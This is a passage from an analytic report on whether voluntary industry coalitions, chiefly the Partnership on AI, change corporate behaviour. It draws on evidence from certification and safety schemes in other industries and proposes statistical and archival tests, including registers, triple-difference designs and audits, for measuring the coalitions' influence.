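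Certification can also push deforestation elsewhere. Heilmayr, Carlson and Benedict (2020), in *Deforestation spillovers from oil palm sustainability certification*, studied other land belonging to companies with certified land, and land near certified mills, in Kalimantan. Deforestation fell on land the government had set aside as forest but rose on land zoned for farming. They could not distinguish the total reduction in deforestation from zero.

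*Environmental and socioeconomic effects of Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil certification* (Sibhatu and Qaim, 2026) reviewed 53 studies and reached a similar conclusion about deforestation. It also found that rigorous studies consistently showed smaller effects than those that did little to rule out other explanations. Enthusiastic reports about PAI that lack a comparison group may well overstate its effects in the same way.

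Companies can even keep a promise completely without its having made any difference. Many palm-oil companies have pledged to stop producing or buying oil from newly cleared land. Stigler, Grabs and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector*, compared plantations whose mills belonged to companies with such pledges against plantations whose mills belonged to companies without them:

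| Mill owner | Deforestation per year, 2001–2012 | Deforestation per year, 2018–2020 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made a pledge | 7.10% | 0.48% | −6.63 |
| Made no pledge | 7.12% | 0.62% | −6.50 |

Most companies that made pledges kept them, but deforestation fell almost as much where the owner had made no pledge. The difference of about 0.1 percentage points was not statistically significant. Stigler and colleagues attribute the general decline to economic conditions and government policy, which made clearing forest less attractive for everyone. It is similarly hard to tell how much PAI contributed to the improvement in Instagram's labelling, because European rules took effect during the same period.

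### Unions, chambers and the power to enforce

Bangladesh's garment industry allows a comparison of two safety schemes that began in 2013 with different people in charge. Both followed the collapse of the Rana Plaza building that April, which killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Two international union federations and a group of mainly European brands, including H&M, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead.

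The Accord gave unions and companies equal numbers of seats on its steering committee, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. It was also a binding contract, so if a brand failed to make its suppliers repair their factories, the unions could take the brand to arbitration and have the decision enforced in court. They brought two cases in 2016, and both brands settled, one for $2.3 million. The Alliance also had outside directors, but unions were not parties to its agreement and could not enforce it.

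The Accord and the Alliance reported similar progress on factory repairs. Both inspected factories, published their findings and stopped members from buying from factories that refused to make repairs. By the end of 2018, when the Alliance closed, each reported that about nine-tenths of the repairs it had required were finished. These are the schemes' own figures, and they do not cover workers' freedom to organise. Union seats may matter more for that freedom than for repairs. The Alliance might also have done less without a stricter rival to match.

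The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), founded in 1993 to certify well-managed forests, balances votes more elaborately than PAI. Its members belong to an economic, an environmental or a social chamber. Each chamber has a third of the votes at the general assembly, so the industry's share doesn't grow when more timber companies join. Within each chamber, the votes are split equally between members from richer countries and members from poorer ones.

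Some evidence suggests that FSC certification helps forests. *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) compared certified with uncertified logging areas in Kalimantan between 2000 and 2008. Certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points and air pollution by 31%, but left more small gaps inside the remaining forest. The study cannot show whether the FSC's three-chamber voting system contributed to these benefits, because every area the FSC certifies comes under that system.

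Arguments about corporate capture continued despite the chambers. Greenpeace International, which helped found the FSC, left in 2018 because it no longer trusted the scheme to protect forests consistently, especially in countries with weak government. Critics have also complained for years that logging companies choose and pay the auditors who certify them. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to overlook problems, even if the general assembly divides its votes fairly.

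### The Global Network Initiative

The closest precedent for PAI in the technology industry is the Global Network Initiative (GNI). Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it in 2008 with human-rights groups, academics and investors, after Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities information that helped them imprison the journalist Shi Tao. Its members promise to protect users' privacy and freedom of expression when governments demand data or censorship. Companies hold half the board seats set aside for members, as they do at PAI, and the other groups share the rest.

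GNI goes further than PAI because it assesses its companies. Independent assessors examine a company's policies and how it handled particular government requests. The board then decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort to follow GNI's principles and improving over time. In January 2014 it decided that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were. In the next round it again approved every company assessed, which now included Facebook and LinkedIn.

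A perfect pass rate could mean only conscientious companies join or that the test is easy. "Good faith" is a lenient standard, since a company can try sincerely and still hand over data it should have protected. But assessors who see real cases can learn things a company would leave out of a case study for PAI.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) resigned from GNI in October 2013. A few months earlier, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, had revealed how much data the agency was collecting from technology companies. American law prevented companies from discussing many of the government's secret demands, even with other GNI members. The EFF no longer wanted to put its name to joint statements when its corporate partners could not tell it about these demands. The first assessments also left out secret national-security requests, because the assessors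 could not examine them.

The EFF's complaint was mainly about a lack of information, which more votes would not have fixed. The problem could arise without anyone acting dishonestly. Some companies challenged the secrecy in court, but even they could have had to keep quiet in meetings. Trade secrets could leave a charity on PAI's board just as uninformed about an unreleased model.

### Which features matter, and for whom

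In 2020, MSI Integrity, a non-profit that grew out of a human-rights clinic at Harvard Law School, published *Not Fit-for-Purpose*, a report based on a decade of research into 40 international initiatives that set standards for companies. The report concluded that the initiatives had failed to hold companies to account, protect people from abuses or provide remedies to victims. Only 13% of them included people affected by the companies' conduct in their governing bodies.

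MSI Integrity mainly studied rules, procedures and experience with the initiatives, and did not systematically compare the conduct of members and non-members. Its findings are therefore stronger evidence that safeguards were missing than that the initiatives had no effect. People who run standards schemes have replied that voluntary standards were always meant to supplement laws. MSI Integrity accepts that the initiatives can be useful for learning and building trust, which is close to what PAI mostly offers.

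The bodies with the best evidence of changed conduct all sent someone to look at a forest or a factory, and they could cost a business its certificate or its customers:

| Body | Outside checks | Main penalty | Power of non-company members | Measured change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | None required | Expulsion, never used in the 1990s | None on the board | Emissions no better than non-members'; fewer accidents |
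| Global Compact | None | Expulsion for not reporting | Few board seats | More policies and more serious concerns among American members |
| Palm-oil roundtable | Yearly audits | Loss of certificate | A minority of board seats | A third less deforestation inside certified plantations |
| FSC | Audits | Loss of certificate | Environmental and social chambers hold two-thirds of votes | Less deforestation in Kalimantan |
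| Bangladesh Accord | Factory inspections | Lost orders for factories, arbitration for brands | Half the steering committee | Most repairs done, by its own count |
| Bangladesh Alliance | Factory inspections | Lost orders for factories | Outside directors, no enforcement by unions | Most repairs done, by its own count |
| GNI | Assessors | Loss of membership | Half the members' seats | No comparison with non-members |

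Results track inspections much more closely than they track seats for non-company members, though seven bodies are too few to separate their effects. Seats may still affect what the inspectors look for. The palm-oil roundtable allowed growers to clear some logged and degraded forest because, according to Carlson and colleagues, companies and charities had to compromise over the standard in 2013. Responsible Care's experience after 2005 shows that inspections alone are not enough. Outside pressure seems to help them work. In his article for the Tuck School of Business, King writes that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members.

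The successes in these industries are hard to copy in AI. In Bangladesh, H&M and Walmart policed their suppliers and could take their orders elsewhere if a factory refused to install fire doors. PAI would have to police Google and Microsoft, which help fund it. Large customers of AI companies would be better placed to copy the clothing brands. For example, a bank or a government department could refuse to buy an AI system whose developer had not reported serious incidents.

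Researchers also had pollution reports required by law and satellite images that anyone could check. Outsiders can likewise see labels on AI-generated images, but not incident records or tests of unreleased models. A factory that installs a fire door usually still has it five years later, whereas a company may replace an AI model within months, so AI inspections would have to be repeated much more often to stay useful.

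## Tests that could show whether a coalition changes company practice

Researchers could test the rival views of the Partnership on AI (PAI) by tracking which proposals fail within the coalition, and by comparing how members and other companies behave before and after PAI publishes guidance. Both tests need records that PAI and its members mostly do not publish.

### A register of proposals

A proposal register would list everything that anyone asks the coalition to do, from starting a project to changing one sentence of a draft. Each entry would contain:

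- the original wording, the date and the name of the proposer
- an estimate, from someone with no stake in the result, of what the proposal would cost each member company
- the source of the money for any work on it
- a quality rating from outside experts who do not know who proposed it
- its fate (published, weakened, dropped or never started) and the names of those who objected

If sponsors dominate the coalition, proposals that would cost them money should fail more often than cheaper proposals of the same quality. If PAI's defenders are right, the cost to sponsors should make little difference.

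Allowing for the quality of proposals can change the conclusion. Suppose a coalition receives 50 cheap proposals and 50 costly ones. Experts rate 40 of the cheap ones as good but only 10 of the costly ones, perhaps because ambitious proposals are harder to draft. The coalition accepts 70% of the good proposals and 20% of the poor ones, whatever their cost. It therefore accepts 30 cheap proposals and 15 costly ones. A critic who looked only at these totals would wrongly blame the sponsors for the difference.

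Cost can also be a good reason to reject a proposal, since guidance that nobody can afford to follow is useless. Researchers should therefore compare proposals that would be expensive for the coalition's funders with proposals that would be equally expensive for companies that don't fund it. An independent coalition would treat the two alike. PAI took a firmer position on bail software than on facial recognition, which fits the view that sponsors dominate, but this is only one comparison, and a register could supply hundreds.

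The quality ratings could be biased too. An engineer may call a proposal impractical because it would disrupt their employer, and a campaigner may call the same proposal modest. If the result depends on which experts do the rating, it is weak evidence.

A register would also miss ideas that people keep to themselves because they expect a refusal. PAI could let partners send such ideas to an independent researcher in confidence, with the date and their reason for holding back. Some partners might invent bold proposals to make PAI look timid, so the experts would have to rate these submissions as well.

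### Votes, seats and lost funders

Other records and events inside a coalition would allow further tests:

| Record or event | If companies control the coalition | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' recorded votes | Company directors vote together against proposals that would cost them all money | They split on such proposals about as often as other directors do |
| A company loses its seat | Proposals that would cost this company succeed more often | Their success rate stays about the same |
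| A large funder leaves | The coalition becomes readier to make demands of that funder | Its demands stay about the same |

Researchers could measure how closely company directors vote together by counting the pairs who vote the same way. Nine directors make 36 pairs, of which 28 (78%) agree in an eight-to-one split and 16 (44%) in a five-to-four split. Researchers can learn little from unanimous votes unless the register also shows which proposals the staff kept from the board.

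PAI's board has already changed in ways that could help test corporate influence. The founders' share of a full board fell from half to a third by 2024, and a director from the BBC replaced one from Apple as chair in 2026. But generative AI took off while the board was expanding, so PAI's agenda would have changed anyway. A narrower test would compare how PAI handled proposals that mainly affect Apple with how it handled those that mainly affect Microsoft, before and after Apple's director left. Even if that test showed no change, companies might still have influence through money or staff time.

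The loss of a funder tests the influence of money more directly. Suppose a company that supplies 15% of a coalition's income stops giving. If fear of losing that income had restrained the staff, we would expect them to become more willing to recommend measures that would cost the company money. We would not expect them to become bolder toward the remaining funders, and they might become more timid, because the coalition now depends more on those funders.

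A company may leave because the coalition has begun to criticise it, so its reason for leaving matters. The best test case would be a company that left because it cut all its donations in a bad year. American charities' public tax returns do not name their donors, so PAI would have to disclose who had stopped giving.

### Comparing members with other companies

Companies that join a coalition may already be planning changes or have a bad reputation to repair, so an improvement after they join is weak evidence that the coalition caused it. Comparing members' progress with that of non-members accounts for differences that stay constant, such as one group starting from a better position, but it does not help if members were already improving faster before they joined.

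Researchers can go further by also looking at practices that the guidance does not mention. Suppose they score members and non-members on both kinds of practice, before and after a coalition publishes its guidance:

| Group and practices | Before | After | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members, practices the guidance covers | 40% | 60% | 20 |
| Members, other practices | 40% | 50% | 10 |
| Non-members, practices the guidance covers | 35% | 45% | 10 |
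| Non-members, other practices | 35% | 42% | 7 |

Members improved by 20 points on the practices in the guidance. Non-members improved by 10, so half of the members' improvement might have happened without the guidance. On practices that the guidance left out, members improved by 10 points and non-members by 7, which suggests that members were improving faster in general. The estimated effect of the guidance is therefore (20 − 10) − (10 − 7) = 7 points.

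Economists call this method a triple difference. *Triple Difference Designs with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2025) recommends it where simpler comparisons would mislead, and reports that more than one in 20 papers in leading economics journals used it in 2025.

If PAI's guidance works, the estimated effect of membership should be positive, and probably larger where the guidance is specific. If membership is mostly ethics washing, the effect should be close to zero, or positive only for easy, visible practices such as publishing a policy. A result of zero would not prove that membership is mostly ethics washing, though, because PAI might work mainly by improving laws that bind every company.

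### When the seven points would be misleading

The seven points measure the effect of the guidance only if members, without it, would also have improved three points more on the practices in the guidance than on other practices, as non-members did. The estimate can still be valid if members improve faster than non-members overall, as *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* (2025) explains, so long as the gap between the two sets of practices would have changed equally in both groups. *Improving causal inference in interrupted time series analysis* (2026) warns that the estimate may remain biased if the two comparisons have different sources of error.

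This assumption fails if companies steer the guidance toward practices they already plan to adopt. One remedy would be to use the register to find good proposals that narrowly failed to get into the final text, and compare them with the recommendations that did.

Members also see drafts early. A company might start labelling images while a working group is still discussing labels, and researchers who began measuring on publication day would miss the improvement. They should take their first measurements before the group meets.

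Non-members can read the guidance too. Suppose three of their ten points came from copying it. Without PAI they would have improved by only seven points on those practices, and the effect on members would be (20 − 7) − (10 − 7) = 10 points, so the original estimate would be too low. *Three's a crowd* (2026) deals with such spillovers by separating groups that the change might affect indirectly from a "pure control" group that it does not reach. A pure control group would be hard to find here, because almost any AI company could have read the documents PAI puts on its website.

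New laws can cause the opposite error. The European Union's rules on marking AI-generated content affect labelling much more than, say, reporting on energy use. If PAI's members do more business in Europe than non-members, the rules will raise members' labelling scores in particular, and the calculation will wrongly count that increase as an effect of PAI.

Researchers can check for some of these problems in data from earlier years. If members were already improving faster than non-members on the relevant practices before PAI began its work, the estimate is probably too high. But earlier data cannot rule out the effect of a law or scandal that arrived at the same time as the guidance.

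### Too few companies

The leading AI developers are too few for an ordinary statistical test. Suppose 30% of non-members follow a practice and researchers want to know whether membership raises this to 50%. They want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it does not. The usual formula gives the number of companies needed in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90

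The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The next term measures how much the results would vary by chance, and the last is the square of the difference. Halving the difference would roughly quadruple the number of companies needed.

The study of the White House's voluntary commitments covered only 16 companies, eight of them PAI partners. With eight companies in each group, researchers would have about a 13% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50%. They would have an 80% chance only if membership raised the figure from 30% to almost 90%. A finding of no significant difference between PAI's partners and other leading developers is therefore very weak evidence that PAI has no effect.

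Researchers could measure many practices at each company, but the results would not be independent, because a company with a large policy team will probably do well on most of them. If eight companies report on 20 practices each, researchers have 160 results. If the correlation between practices at the same company is 0.3, the 160 results carry about as much information as 24 independent ones, and measuring more practices at the same eight companies could not raise that number above 27.

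Studying changes within each company helps because it removes the effect of habits that influence all of the company's practices equally. If the remaining correlation were only 0.05, the 160 results would be worth about 82 independent ones, close to the 90 needed. But a company that hires a new team to label images may improve all its labelling practices at once, and researchers could mistake that single event for ten separate ones.

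### Staggered joining, pilots and traces in single cases

Another test is to compare companies that join at different times, because the late joiners show what happens without membership until they join. For example, companies signed the White House's voluntary commitments on AI at three different times. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023 (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). Eight more signed that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple signed in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024).

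The timing is of limited help. Two months is too short to see much change in a company, and only Apple waited a year. The order was also not random, since most of the best-known developers signed at the start. After Apple joined, none of the 16 companies remained outside for comparison. Using the early signatories as the comparison from then on could mislead researchers, because the commitments might still have been changing those companies' behaviour.

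PAI could create a better comparison through its pilots, in which partners try out a recommendation. It could pick ten recommendations and help each company adopt five of them, chosen at random for that company, this year and the other five next year. The company's reputation and plans then couldn't affect which recommendations got help first. This would test PAI's practical support, but not whether publishing guidance has any effect by itself.

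In process tracing, researchers study one decision in detail and look for evidence that is much more likely under one explanation than another. For example, they might start by thinking it equally likely that PAI or something else led a company to add labels, then find an engineer's request, written before the decision, that cites PAI's guidance. If such a request would exist in 60% of cases where PAI was responsible and 10% of cases where it was not, the odds that PAI was responsible become six to one, a probability of about 86%.

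A press release in which a company praises PAI after the decision is much weaker evidence. If companies would issue one in 90% of cases where PAI was responsible and 60% of cases where it was not, the probability that PAI was responsible rises only from 50% to 60%. These percentages are guesses, but if researchers write them down first, they have to judge how strong a document is as evidence before they see which conclusion it supports.

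Process tracing can work with a single company, so it avoids the sample problem, but it cannot show how often PAI has the same effect elsewhere. It also depends on which documents the company releases. A product manager may cite PAI to defend a decision the team had already made.

### The records needed

Most of these tests depend on information that only a few people can provide:

| Record | Who could supply it | What it would help to show |
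|---|---|---|
| Minutes, drafts and a proposal register | Coalition staff | Which proposals fail, and when |
| Votes and attendance | The board's secretary | Whether companies vote together |
| Each company's yearly gifts | The coalition | Whether money affects the agenda |
| Dated commitments | Companies | What changed after the guidance |
| Product tests | Outside researchers | Whether products match company policies |
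| Audits of internal systems | Independent auditors | Conduct that outsiders cannot see |
| E-mails and engineering records | Companies, or courts in a lawsuit | Why a company changed |

Published minutes would help researchers settle the dispute over PAI only if they recorded details such as "two companies objected to the word 'stop', and the staff replaced it", rather than just "members discussed facial recognition". They should also record when someone withdraws a proposal before a vote.

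A useful commitment states the company's current practice as well as a deadline. If a company promises to label every image from its generator by 1 March, it should also report what share it labels today. Otherwise it could promise something it already does and count that as uptake.

### The auditors that six companies have promised to hire

The largest AI companies may soon have outside audits, but researchers may not get to read them. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI, on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks: internal controls on models, a team that checks that those controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord creates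 no new legal requirements.

There were no dates at first. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also "will aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

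According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the auditors report to the board committee. Neither the terms it describes nor the reported December commitments require the findings to be published. A company could therefore meet its deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December, without ever telling the public what the auditor found.

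The accord also leaves open who counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's safety controls and then assesses them. An auditor might also agree to examine so little that a favourable report means almost nothing. Both problems are real, although Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and so has a commercial interest in strict qualifications for auditors.

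Shortly before the accord, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations proposed stricter terms in a letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter covers evaluators who work inside AI companies. It would bar AI companies from owning or governing these evaluators' organisations, and from making payment depend on the findings. Evaluators would get the same access as a company's highly trusted employees, control over what they write, and protection against retaliation. They could also publish their findings and evidence, which is the most useful of these terms for research on coalitions.

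State law may make some results public sooner. Illinois now requires developers of the most advanced models to have independent audits every year and sets requirements for publishing the results, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that contributed to the bill's wording. California has created a register of AI auditors and banned unregistered ones from offering audits. How useful the Illinois audits will be depends on whether companies have to publish detailed findings or only a summary.

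Even full publication would not settle the dispute over PAI. Google, Meta and OpenAI are partners, while Anthropic, Nvidia and SpaceX are not on the partner list from PAI's review of 2025. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so PAI's partners would take the top three places by chance one time in 20. The audits are also supposed to cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so they could help to test PAI's guidance on foundation models but would provide little evidence about its guidance on synthetic media.

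### Confidentiality, cost and gaming

Companies and some advocacy groups would object that publishing minutes makes people less honest. Participants in PAI's work on synthetic media valued the trust that let them speak freely, and an engineer who expects their remarks to be published may send a lawyer to the next meeting instead. PAI could publish minutes two years late and identify speakers only as "a company" or "a charity", but readers could still easily identify some of them, such as a company that objected to a rule about iPhones.

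Some information should stay secret for longer, such as a method for getting a model to explain how to make a weapon. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter allows companies to remove material temporarily to protect security, privacy, customers' information or intellectual property. This seems better than keeping whole reports private, as long as the company doesn't have the final say on what counts as intellectual property. Secrecy also disadvantages companies that are excluded from the discussions. Smaller AI labs were unhappy that the US government was keeping its AI rulebook private, as Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

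Cost is a weak objection to a proposal register. One full-time employee at $120,000 a year would have added about 1.4% to PAI's spending in 2024. Audits cost far more, and they have to be repeated because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. Desai warns that expensive audits could shut out smaller developers. That would also damage the research, because many of the potential comparison companies outside PAI are small. A foundation or government could pay for their audits.

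Companies may also learn to do well on whatever researchers measure. A platform could recognise the files that auditors usually upload and label them but miss most others. Inside the coalition, companies could exaggerate what a proposal would cost, and staff could split one easy recommendation into five to make the success rate look better.

Changing the measures every year makes it harder for platforms to prepare for the test, but it also makes it impossible to compare one year with the next. Researchers could keep half of the test items the same and public, and replace the other half each year with secret ones. If a platform's score rose by 30 points on the public items and by five on the secret ones, most of the improvement would probably come from preparing for the test.
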